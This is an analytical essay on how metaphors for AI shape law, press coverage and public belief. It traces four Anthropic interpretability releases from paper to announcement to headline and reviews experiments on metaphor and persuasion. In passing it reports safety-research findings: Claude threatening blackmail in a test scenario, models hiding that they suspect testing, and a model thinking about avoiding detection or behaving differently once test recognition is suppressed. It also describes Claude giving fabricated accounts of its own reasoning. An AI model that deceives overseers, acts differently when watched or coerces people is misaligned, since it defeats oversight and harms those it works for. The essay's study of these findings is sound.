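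Maas lists "black box" among his 55 metaphors for AI. It draws attention to opacity and the lack of accountability that comes with it, but distracts from the people who made the choices behind a system, and makes the technology seem like a single incomprehensible thing that nobody can change. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts it with "organism", which suggests something scientists can investigate and explain. A lawmaker who thinks of AI as a black box may therefore give up on explanations and test the outputs, while one who thinks of it as an organism may fund research into how it works.

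Judges can also reintroduce metaphors that legislators tried to keep out. Maas points out that courts in many countries read legal terms according to their ordinary meaning. If a law says that a decision must be "explainable", a court might accept any explanation that would satisfy an ordinary person. For a language model, that could be a fluent paragraph that has little to do with what the model computed. Legislators who want a faithful explanation would have to say so in the law.

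The review is more convincing on how metaphors could matter than on how much they did. Maas often reports that scholars have "argued" for an effect, which is fair because nobody can test what would have happened with a different metaphor. The United States would have had reasons to create something like Cyber Command even if everyone had compared the internet to a library.

### Where the influence can be traced

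The clearest documented case comes from the UK, where the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of AI* in May 2024. The report called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge AI poses. The committee explained that public policy mostly relies on being able to check the reasons for a decision, and that with some AI those reasons "may be strictly unknowable". According to Wired-Gov's summary, the committee concluded that if nobody can view the chain of reasoning, the models' outputs must be tested more strongly.

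The committee's printed reasoning shows how it went from the metaphor to recommending testing, as an engineer would with a literal black box. The committee would probably have recommended testing without the metaphor, since testing is a good idea for other reasons. The metaphor may have done more harm through the words "strictly unknowable". Interpretability researchers say that they know only some of a model's reasons, or none of them, but few say that nobody could ever know them. A government that believed this would have no reason to fund interpretability research.

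The influence of Andreessen Horowitz on the House of Lords is much harder to establish. The firm submitted *written evidence on Large Language Models* to an inquiry by the Communications and Digital Committee. Parts of it match Casado's statement to the Senate almost word for word, except that "America's place as a technological beacon" has become "the U.K.s place". The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI*, begins by noting that some people think the developments are over-hyped while others fear machines that will "far outstrip our comprehension", and this opening does not claim that anyone has solved the black box problem.

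Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* reports that in November 2024 Tina Stowell, chair of the Communications and Digital Committee, urged the government to avoid policies that limit open-source AI. The firm had wanted this, but nothing connects her position to the false sentence about black boxes. She was arguing for competition and small companies, and her committee had also questioned witnesses from Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face, two organisations that promote open models.

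The Senate doesn't seem to have believed that claim either. In its May 2024 roadmap for AI policy, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which had organised the forums, still treated black boxes as a current problem. It warned that opacity may be unacceptable wherever the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. The group had heard from Casado, Capps, Rudin and many others by then, and it didn't say who had persuaded it.

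In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan acknowledged that researchers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, and it recommended an interpretability research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced technology. The administration wanted models predictable enough to use in defence, where lives depend on them. It wasn't proposing to restrain AI until someone understood it. Amodei's essay had called for more interpretability research three months earlier, but so had many other people. The plan didn't credit him or anyone else with the idea, and it didn't mention an MRI.

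## How do findings change between the paper, the announcement and the headline?

Few lawmakers or newspaper readers open an interpretability paper. Anthropic usually publishes a long technical paper together with a short announcement for a general audience, and journalists work from one or the other. The company can strengthen a claim or drop a caveat when it summarises the paper, and a newsroom can do the same when it reports the findings. Sometimes the paper's own wording is already too strong. Comparing the paper, the announcement and the news coverage can show where the changes happened for four of Anthropic's releases from 2024 to 2026.

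### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic's researchers published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, subtitled "Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet". Anthropic announced it as *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, and Axios covered it the same week under the headline *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024). The wording changed from "features" in the paper's subtitle to "mind" in the announcement and "brain" in the headline. The Axios article was more careful than its headline, reporting that the researchers had mapped "portions" of the model's mind, a word it put in quotation marks.

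At the top, Anthropic's announcement called the work "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". Further down, it described the result as a "rough conceptual map" of one layer in the middle of the model. Its last paragraphs added that the features found were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, and that finding all of them with the same method would take far more computing power than training the model had. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* told readers that the research was very early and had found millions of features out of perhaps billions. It also credited the "first ever detailed look" sentence to the paper instead of the announcement, which suggests that the reporter was working mainly from the announcement.

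The largest autoencoder in the paper had room for 34 million features, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. Anthropic's announcement used only the word "millions", which was fair. A year later, Amodei's essay gave the number as over 30 million, which is right only if one counts the features that were inactive in the sample.

The public remembers the Golden Gate Bridge from this research. The researchers had found a feature that was active when the model read about the bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, or was shown a photograph of it. When they held the feature at ten times its highest observed strength and asked Claude about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. For 24 hours that week, visitors to Anthropic's website could talk to a version of the model with the feature strengthened.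 According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would advise someone with $10 to spend it on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

The arithmetic is easy to follow in the invented "oven" model. Suppose its baking feature never goes above 3 in ordinary text, and someone sets it to 30. The activation for the dough sentence was 3 parts baking and 2 parts "a place comes next", or (3, 5, 2). It is now

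30 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (30, 32, 2)

The place feature is still there, but baking swamps it, and the model will probably go on about bread whatever the sentence was.

Such an experiment shows that a feature affects what the model writes, but not what the feature does at its usual strength, which other parts of the model use it, or how the model answers a question about the bridge when nobody has changed the feature's strength. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that having the features doesn't reveal how the model uses them. The later experiment that swapped Texas for California was a better test of understanding because it checked a specific prediction.

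The people who chatted with the model had even less evidence to judge by, since a hidden instruction to keep mentioning the bridge would have produced much the same conversation. Anthropic told them that there was no such instruction and that it had made "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change involved one feature, but its effect was hardly precise, since the bridge turned up in most replies. The demonstration page linked to the paper but didn't repeat the caveat about the small subset. VentureBeat's headline, unlike that page, described the model as having been "tricked". This was inaccurate, because tricking someone means giving them false information, and the researchers had instead changed the model's activations.

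### "Tracing the thoughts of a large language model"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, has a metaphor in its title and spends many pages qualifying it. Anthropic replaced "biology" with "thoughts" in the title of its announcement and made several claims about how Claude thinks, including that it may have "a kind of universal 'language of thought'". The researchers had asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used the same features for smallness and for opposites each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. These results are good evidence of shared concepts for simple words, but "language of thought" is a philosopher's term for a much more ambitious idea.

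Another claim was about how Claude adds 36 and 59. It used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When someone asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, as schools teach. The announcement presented this as Claude being unaware of its own method, which fits the result fairly well.

Anthropic stated clearly that, even on short, simple prompts, the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation performed by Claude". This limit came before most of the examples, where a journalist would be likely to see it, but it also weakens one of them. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it said it had done a calculation. Anthropic reported "no evidence at all" that any such calculation had occurred, but the method could have missed it. The case is stronger when the user supplies a wrong hint, because the researchers could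 then see Claude working backwards from the hint to steps that would justify it.

The announcement said that the method explains only "a fraction of the computation" behind each answer, but it left out a more useful limit, that the graphs had given satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts. Anthropic instead described the examples as simple tasks "representative of ten crucial model behaviors". A reader could easily take this to mean that the method usually works on such tasks, whereas the paper describes its published cases as a biased sample.

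Some journalists reported the method's limits. In *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings of a large language model*, MIT Technology Review quoted Josh Batson of Anthropic as saying that his team might be looking at only a few per cent of what goes on in the model. Fortune also warned that the method was only an approximation. Headline writers were less careful. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* at least makes clear that the microscope is a metaphor, but "cracks open" suggests that the job is finished. IBM also makes language models, and one of its scientists said in the article that the company had seen similar structures in them.

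Scientists, as well as reporters and headline writers, add to the confusion when they speak in public. In November 2025 the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast a report on Anthropic that included its blackmail test. In it, Batson compared the team's work with putting someone in an MRI scanner, showing them many films and finding neurons that respond to scenes of panic. If the same neurons later became active, one could conclude that the person was seeing panic. The comparison helps explain how researchers label a feature, but it is also a reverse inference of the kind Poldrack criticised, and MRI scanners can't pick out individual neurons.

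### "Turning Claude's thoughts into text"

The May 2026 paper on natural language autoencoders (NLAs) offered "unsupervised explanations" of activations. Anthropic called them thoughts in the subtitle of its announcement and wrote in the opening paragraph that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". The announcement's list of results words one finding more cautiously than another, though both came from the same method and have the same chance of error. NLAs "suggested" that two Claude models believed they were being tested more often than they let on, but "revealed" that one of the models was thinking about how to avoid detection.

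In the announcement, the company also said that NLAs, unlike earlier tools, produce something that "does speak for itself". Towards the end, it qualified the earlier claim by warning that the descriptions can be wrong and need checking against other evidence.

The NLA's descriptions sound like thoughts partly because of how it was trained. Anthropic quoted one from the blackmail test: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The NLA picked up this style from another Claude model's guesses about what a model might be thinking, and a penalty in later training discouraged the descriptions from drifting too far from it. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, pointed out that the "internal monologue" voice is therefore partly inherited. The model may still have suspected a test, but the first-person voice isn't evidence that it did. The announcement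 doesn't mention the other model's guesses, so a reader would have needed the paper or a careful blogger to learn where the style came from.

On the day of the release, Glitchwire, a small news site, published *Anthropic Just Read Claude's Hidden Thoughts For The First Time* (2026). The word "thoughts" came from Anthropic, but Glitchwire added "For The First Time", although Anthropic had written that it and many other researchers had already explored similar techniques. In its summary, Glitchwire also described NLAs as catching deceptive behaviour "before it reaches users". Anthropic has used NLAs to examine models before releasing them, but it says they are too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

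### A "space to ponder"

Anthropic's researchers put their main comparison in the title of their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, but explained that they didn't claim to have found the full architecture that global workspace theory ascribes to the brain. Anthropic shortened the title to *A global workspace in language models* and wrote of "how Claude's mind works". In a video, the company said, "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us."

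The paper and the announcement differ in two ways that matter more than their titles. In the paper, the researchers declined to claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model. Their example was a harmful habit that training has made automatic, which might bypass the J-space as routine skills such as writing grammatical Spanish do. In the announcement, Anthropic called the lens imperfect but said it was optimistic about catching problems that other monitoring would miss, and left out the example.

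The company also wrote that people could now distinguish decisions Claude makes "deliberately" from those that happen automatically. The researchers were much less sure. They had tested tasks where the difference was obvious, and they wrote that they could not predict whether an arbitrary task would use the J-space. They also warned that some of the lens's word lists make no sense to them. Someone who had seen only the spider example would not expect this.

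Journalists mostly kept a different caveat, that Anthropic hadn't shown that Claude feels anything. Axios included it near the top of its story and named Anthropic as the source of the claim in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder*. But it left out the limits of the lens and described the J-space as a "separate area", although the J-space's patterns share their neurons with everything else. It also retold an example from the video, in which researchers asked Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying out an unrelated sentence. Two years earlier, they had to force the model to think about the bridge.

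The Indian Express' *Anthropic researchers find Claude has a hidden 'thinking' workspace* put "thinking" in quotation marks, repeated the caveat about consciousness and noted that others had been sceptical of the company's earlier claims. In *Inside AI's mind*, a column in Hong Kong's The Standard, Au called the J-space "a small thinking room". He reported the researchers' statement that the result doesn't show that Claude has feelings, and joked that everyone should keep quiet about this because the AI party needs the hype. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, added that the result doesn't show an absence of experience either. At the other extreme, Tom's Guide began its headline with the company's own sentence, *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*, and added that the AI "has created its own brain space".

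The caveat about feelings probably got so much coverage partly because Anthropic gave it its own section, headed "What about consciousness?", while the limits of the lens got a few sentences near the end. Journalists also know that readers will wonder about consciousness, and probably don't expect the same curiosity about vocabulary tokens.

The Chinese business site Huxiu makes a sharper criticism in *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026). It accepts that Anthropic separated conscious access from experience, but argues that Anthropic's title, borrowed theory and experimental design still give the impression that Claude has an inner world. It argues that the motive is commercial, because rival models now perform about equally well and no benchmark can refute a claim about an inner life. It also argues that the talk of consciousness drew attention away from the more important result,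 that Claude recognised a safety test and behaved differently when researchers suppressed that recognition.

Part of Huxiu's criticism is unfair. Anthropic gave the safety test several paragraphs and called the result concerning, and Axios reported the company's hopes of detecting scheming. The theory was also of some scientific use. Nanda, in the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, wrote that it seemed to have made useful predictions, though he warned against reading too much into explanations made after the results were known. But Huxiu is right that a caveat in one section can't undo the impression the rest of the text creates. Dehaene and Naccache urged caution but also described what the lens does as "mind reading", in quotation marks.

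Huxiu's own article drops qualifications in its summary and in the title that appears when someone shares the link. In the summary, Huxiu says that Claude resorted to threats once the researchers had erased its recognition of the test, but Anthropic reported threats only "some of the time". The headline on the page is a question about whether the research really shows that Claude has an inner world, while the shared title states as fact that structures resembling the mechanisms of human consciousness have organised themselves inside Claude.

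### Where the overstatement came in

| | May 2024 | March 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in the paper | An autoencoder finds interpretable features in a large commercial model | Graphs explain part of how a model produces some answers | A model can describe activations well enough to rebuild most of them | A small set of patterns supports reports and reasoning |
| Metaphor in the paper | Dictionary | Biology, microscope | Explanation | Global workspace |
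| Claim in the announcement | A first detailed look inside, with millions of concepts found | Claude plans ahead and sometimes fakes its reasoning | Researchers can read what Claude thinks but doesn't say | Claude has a mental workspace, and researchers can see into it |
| Metaphor in the announcement | Map of a mind | Microscope, tracing thoughts | Turning thoughts into text | Mental workspace |
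| A headline | *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (Axios) | *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* (IBM) | *Anthropic Just Read Claude's Hidden Thoughts For The First Time* (Glitchwire) | *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (Axios) |
| Limit stated in the announcement | Small subset of features | Fraction of the computation | Descriptions can be wrong | Lens is approximate; no proof of feelings |
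| Limit left out of the announcement | Most of the 34 million features never active in a large sample | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts | Style comes partly from imagined thoughts | Watching the J-space may not be enough |
| Coverage that kept a limit | VentureBeat | MIT Technology Review | Dubach | The Indian Express |
| Main source of overstatement | Announcement's title, then the headline | Announcement, then the headline | Announcement, then the headline | Paper's title for the comparison with the brain; announcement for the rest |

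In each case, Anthropic had chosen the mental word before any journalist wrote a headline. "Mind", "thoughts" and "workspace" all appear in its own titles. Newsrooms then added their own errors, such as writing "for the first time" or describing a "separate area". The company and the press are therefore each responsible for part of the problem.

Four cases can't establish how often any of this happens. All are famous and come from one company, and some of the headlines were chosen because they are bad. Even if four randomly chosen releases all overstated their findings, the true rate of overstatement could plausibly be as low as 40%. Measuring the rate would require a large sample of releases from many laboratories and people to compare each claim with the paper using fixed rules. Researchers have done this for health news.

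### Press releases and health news

Petroc Sumner of Cardiff University and his colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared these with the journal articles they described and with the 668 resulting news stories. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the article, for example by saying that one thing causes another when the researchers had found only a correlation.

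| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For causal claims, 81% of news stories exaggerated when the press release did, compared with 18% when it didn't, so the odds of exaggeration were about 20 times higher. The table also shows that when the press release didn't exaggerate, journalists still did in 10% to 18% of stories. Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more coverage, so the universities seem to have gained little from them.

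These figures don't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. Press officers and journalists may be prone to exaggerate the same studies independently. In 2019 Rachel Adams and colleagues, including Sumner, reported a randomised trial that addressed this problem. Nine press offices let them edit 312 press releases on health research before publication. For each release, the researchers chose at random whether to bring the headline and main claims into line with the evidence, add an explicit statement about causality, do both, or leave the text alone. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

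The added statements didn't put journalists off. The media covered 53% of the press releases assigned a statement and 56% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. But such statements appeared in only 15% of the stories in the first group and 10% in the second, which is also within the range of chance. Some press offices had removed the added statements, and some had included similar ones on their own. When the researchers compared press releases as published, 20% of stories included such a statement if the press release did, and almost none did otherwise. This comparison is less reliable because the press offices that kept the statements may differ in other ways.

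The trial suggests that an AI company loses little coverage by including a caveat, and that readers almost certainly won't see one if the company leaves it out. Most journalists will drop the caveat anyway, so it helps to make the headline and main claim accurate without it. "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" is followed by a good list of limitations, but the headline itself is inaccurate.

The comparison with health news has limits. Sumner's team measured exaggeration against peer-reviewed articles, while Anthropic publishes its interpretability papers on its own website, sometimes with commentary from outsiders it has invited. A method that measures only departures from the paper will miss any exaggeration in the paper itself. It is also much easier to agree on whether a sentence says "causes" than on whether "thought" is an exaggeration.

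### Measuring human language

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University found a way to measure part of this in 2024. Their measure, AnthroScore, hides the name of the machine in a sentence and asks a language model which pronoun would best fill the gap. The score is

A = ln (probability of "he", "she" and similar words ÷ probability of "it" and similar words)

If "The model" is hidden in the sentence "The model believes that this is a test," human pronouns might get a probability of 0.6 and "it" 0.1. The score is then ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8. For "The model has 18 layers," the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.5, which gives about −3.2. A score of zero means the rest of the sentence suits a person and a thing equally well. The researchers don't need a list of forbidden words, and they found that the scores agreed with human judgments.

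By this measure, human-like wording increased steadily over 15 years of computing research papers, and papers about language models had the most. News headlines scored higher than the papers they cited. This fits the four releases, where both scientists and journalists contribute to the human-like wording.

Jo Mackiewicz of Iowa State University and colleagues got a more reassuring result from a collection of news articles with more than 20 billion words. They searched for "AI" and "ChatGPT" followed by verbs such as "knows", "thinks" and "needs". Of these verbs, "needs" most often followed "AI", with 661 cases, and "knows" most often followed "ChatGPT", with only 32. Many of the cases didn't really attribute a mind to AI, since a writer who says that AI needs data may mean it in the same sense as a car needing petrol. Both results can be true, because headlines can use more human language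 than papers even if such language is rare in the news overall.

Neither method measures overstatement. For example, "Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box" uses no human verb for the model but still overstates the findings. "Claude planned to end the line with 'rabbit'" would probably get a high score, although the researchers have good evidence for it.

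## Do metaphors for AI change what people believe?

Critics of words like "mind" and "thoughts" usually assume that plainer wording would change what readers believe. Psychologists can test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same facts in different words. They first did so with metaphors for social problems, and some of the early results were so striking that people still cite them in arguments about AI.

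### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison and asked them what the city should do. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions.

The researchers had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus. Those who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The students applied the same ideas to crime. Most favoured policing and punishment whichever version they read, but more did so when crime was described as a beast. Those who read about crime as a virus were more likely to suggest reducing poverty and improving schools.

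Four online experiments, with between 185 and 347 participants each, examined how this might work. A single word, "beast" or "virus", was enough to produce the effect. Giving a synonym for one of these words before reading a report without a metaphor made no difference, so the word's associations weren't enough by themselves. The metaphor also influenced which aspect of the problem people wanted to investigate when it came in the first sentence of the report, but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people take in whatever they read next. If so, a metaphor should have the most effect in a headline, because people read it before the rest of the report.

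Most participants said the crime statistics had influenced them and did not mention the metaphor. Yet the two groups differed more in the measures they proposed than Democrats and Republicans did, according to Thibodeau and Boroditsky. They found the effect again in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), where people chose measures from a list instead of proposing their own.

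Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version, so any difference between people who read that crime was a beast and people who read that it was a virus could have come from either metaphor or both. The crime report also contained phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", that could extend either metaphor. Steen and his colleagues therefore added a version that called crime a "problem", and wrote further versions without the supporting phrases. In two of their four experiments, they also asked for people's preferences both before and after reading.

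Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor, either in Dutch with a real city or in English with Addison. People became more favourable to enforcement after reading any version, including the neutral one. The first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, so they made the fourth experiment large enough and again found no effect.

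Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that public opinion about crime had shifted since their earlier experiments. The metaphors still had an influence in two new experiments that took account of this shift. Such a shift could plausibly matter, since a metaphor can't push many people towards a measure they already support. But if the effect depends on the state of opinion about crime, we can't assume it will carry over to AI.

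*Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) summarises reviews that combine the results of many such experiments. The reviews found that metaphors are slightly more persuasive than literal wording on average, but that the effects vary a lot. Some metaphors make a text less persuasive.

Their own experiments suggest one reason for the variation. In the first, 331 people read an opinion piece that said a region would be "trapped", "entangled" or "involved" in a war. Readers of the version with "entangled" and other less familiar metaphors rated the writing as clearer and more believable than readers of the literal version did (5.63 versus 5.28 on a seven-point scale). People who thought better of the writing also thought better of the policy it recommended, but this link is weaker evidence because the researchers randomly assigned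 which version people read, not whether they liked it. Two further experiments with a shorter text did not find this route from metaphor to opinion of the policy, but found another, through enjoyment of the text. A fresh comparison like "a space to ponder" might well make an article about AI more enjoyable without changing what anyone believes about the model.

### Would you trust a product that "knows" things?

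In the first large test with AI, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people which of two invented products they would trust more. There were eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers. The researchers wrote two short descriptions of each product, one plain and one anthropomorphic, meaning that it gave the machine human capacities. Participants always saw one product in a pair described anthropomorphically and the other described plainly.

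People chose the product with the human description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the wording made no difference. The margin of error is between one and two percentage points, so any effect of the wording on these choices was very small. When asked which product would give most users better results, people also chose the one with the human description 51% of the time.

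The researchers described products using four kinds of human-like language, and in the first study one kind seemed to make products more appealing. People chose products that "know" or "decide" things 56.5% of the time. In a second study, the researchers swapped the kinds of language between products, and the figure fell to 49.8%. The products that had done well with this language before, investment and hobby advisers and personal assistants, were now described as independent agents, and people again slightly preferred the human-like versions. The earlier result therefore probably had more to do with those products than with words like "know".

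Another of the four kinds was biological metaphor, such as "neurons" and "synapses". Across both studies combined, people picked the product with the biological description 48% of the time, which is well within the range of chance. This is the closest test in these experiments to the "AI biology" of interpretability research, but the similarity is limited because the metaphors described what a product is made of, not how well anyone understands it.

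Many participants commented that they trusted neither product and had picked the one that could do less damage. One would sooner trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. The study could therefore show which of two descriptions people preferred, but not whether human-like language makes people trust AI more in general.

Trust may also depend on people's experience of using the product. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) varied the metaphor that introduced a chatbot, such as a toddler or an experienced butler, while keeping its behaviour the same. Their 260 participants rated the chatbot better when the metaphor suggested less competence, presumably because it then exceeded their expectations. A metaphor that suggests high competence can evidently work against the people who chose it, at least when users can check the claim themselves, which newspaper readers can't do with a claim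 about an AI microscope.

### Matched texts about AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. It examined beliefs about AI instead of choices between products, and gave participants much more to read. Each read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and purchases. The researchers had edited the excerpts into two versions with the same content, one describing AI in human-like terms and the other in plain terms.

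For example, one excerpt described a model that learned to add numbers only after unusually long training. In the human-like version, models struggle and then "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on". In the plain version, the model's accuracy stays low and then suddenly improves. The editors also changed who acts. In one version a model writes an essay, and in the other people use the model to generate one.

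A fifth group read three unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's report that Claude had threatened to blackmail an executive. Hou and colleagues added this group to find out whether reading anything for half an hour could change people's views. Without it, a finding of no effect might only mean that the questionnaire could not detect a change.

All the participants lived in the United States, and none had studied computer science. The results include the 815 of 900 people who passed a reading test, with between 162 and 191 in each of the four main groups and 97 in the fifth. Before and after reading, they answered questions on five subjects: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

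The table shows how the average answers changed in the two groups that read about language models and the group that read about dangers. The last column compares the human-like and plain versions with both technologies combined.

| Subject and scale | Change after human-like text | Change after plain text | Change after text on dangers | Bayes factor for no effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
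| Responsibility of the AI itself (rank from 1 to 3, where 1 is most responsible) | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.07 | 7.3 |
| Loss of control (five points) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.14 | 7.1 |
| Replacement of workers (0 to 1) | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 9.2 |
| Safety testing works (five points) | +0.18 | +0.27 | −0.32 | 8.0 |
| AI is good for society (five points) | +0.13 | +0.13 | −0.40 | 8.2 |

The human-like and plain versions had much the same effect, but the articles about dangers made people think worse of AI and of safety testing.

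The researchers measured worry about losing control with different questions before and after the reading, so the apparent fall in every group, even the one that read about dangers, may reflect the change in questions. One of the earlier statements, that AI can influence people's opinions, is easier to agree with than one of the later ones, that humans may be unable to turn AI off. Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem. All the groups started at about the same level, and those who had read about dangers ended up the most worried.

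### What a Bayes factor adds

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data, because a conventional significance test can't show that wording has no effect. A nonsignificant result may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one.

Imagine two people betting on the difference between the groups. Ann thinks that wording makes no difference, so she puts her money on values close to zero. Ben thinks that it makes some difference but doesn't know how much, so he has to spread his money over a wide range. If the difference turns out to be close to zero, Ann wins, because Ben had staked very little there. The Bayes factor for no effect is the ratio of their stakes on what actually happened:

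BF₀₁ = probability of the data if wording has no effect ÷ probability of the data if it has one

For views on whether AI is good for society, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 8.2. Someone who had thought before the study that an effect and no effect were equally likely should give "no effect" a probability of 8.2/9.2, or about 89%. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong, and anything between ⅓ and 3 is inconclusive. When Hou and colleagues analysed the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, with factors from 3.8 to 9.2, and was inconclusive on the other.

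The result depends partly on how widely Ben spreads his money. When the observed difference is almost exactly zero, the factor is approximately

BF₀₁ ≈ √(1 + τ²/s²)

where s is the standard error of the difference and τ is the typical size of effect that Ben expects. For the language-model texts and the question about society, τ was 0.5 points and s works out at about 0.076, which gives 6.6. If Ben had expected effects half as large, the factor would have been 3.4, and with effects half as large again, 9.9. Hou and colleagues tried all three values and mostly reached the same conclusions, but 0.5 is a generous allowance. The articles about dangers moved opinion on this question by only 0.4.

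The standard error suggests that the true difference between the two wordings is probably less than 0.15 points in either direction on a five-point scale. Any immediate effect on this question is therefore much smaller than that of three alarming articles.

The evidence is less clear on loss of control, which worries many critics of human-like language. Among people who read about language models, worry fell 0.12 points less after the human-like version, but the true difference could be from about zero to nearly 0.3. The Bayes factor was 1.9, which is inconclusive. It rises to 7.1 when recommendation systems are included, partly because the small difference for those systems was in the opposite direction and nearly cancelled out the first. Hou and colleagues couldn't establish whether the effect differs between the two technologies.

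To test whether readers adopt human-like language, the researchers also asked participants to describe a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, both before and after reading. A language model counted the human-like phrases, and the researchers checked a sample of its work. Use of these phrases didn't clearly increase more among participants who read the human-like version than among those who read the plain one.

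### What both versions told their readers

Hou and colleagues changed the verbs but kept the facts, including one that is central to interpretability. Participants who read the human-like text about language models learned that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while those who read the plain text learned that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Both groups had therefore just read something very similar to a later question, which was whether AI may increasingly act in ways that nobody fully understands.

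Both versions also compared the study of large models with the study of strange natural phenomena. In the reading test, the correct answer to a question about this comparison was that researchers treat the models "as black-box experiments similar to natural phenomena". The experiment therefore can't show how the black-box or nature metaphor affects people, because readers of both versions encountered both metaphors.

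The topic of the articles seems to have affected readers more than the verbs did. People who read about language models later scored about 0.4 points higher on loss of control than people who read about recommendation systems, whichever wording they got. The two sets of articles differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that "nobody fully understands" caused the difference, but that possibility is worth testing directly.

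Other researchers have changed the message along with the wording, and found larger effects. In a nationally representative survey experiment reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures of friendly robots or menacing film machines had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text. The Pandora's box metaphor also warns that AI will release evils nobody can put back, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the metaphor from that of the warning. People seldom encounter the two separately in politics.

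### The images people choose for themselves

Metaphors might also reflect what people already think about AI. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked nearly 13,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…". After removing some answers, including those that seemed to come from ChatGPT, they had 11,790 metaphors and sorted most of them into 20 groups. People compared AI to a tool, a library, a friend, a teacher, a thief and a god.

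Over the period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, according to the researchers' automatic scores. People who called AI a "brain" or a "god" tended to trust it more, and those who called it a "thief" trusted it less. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% in willingness to use AI.

Those are substantial figures for a single sentence from each person, but the survey can't show that the metaphors caused the trust. An illustrator who believes that AI companies took her work might call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. Human-like language also doesn't always go with trust. Cheng and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to describe AI in human terms, although women tend to trust it less.

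### Do stories work on legislators?

Maas argues in his review that a metaphor could matter a great deal without changing public opinion if it reached the people who write laws. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI policy laboratory at Purdue University, tested how legislators respond to stories. Working with a think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States an invitation to an online seminar on AI. Each legislator received one of six emails at random. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after facial recognition software made a mistake. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control email only introduced the organisation.

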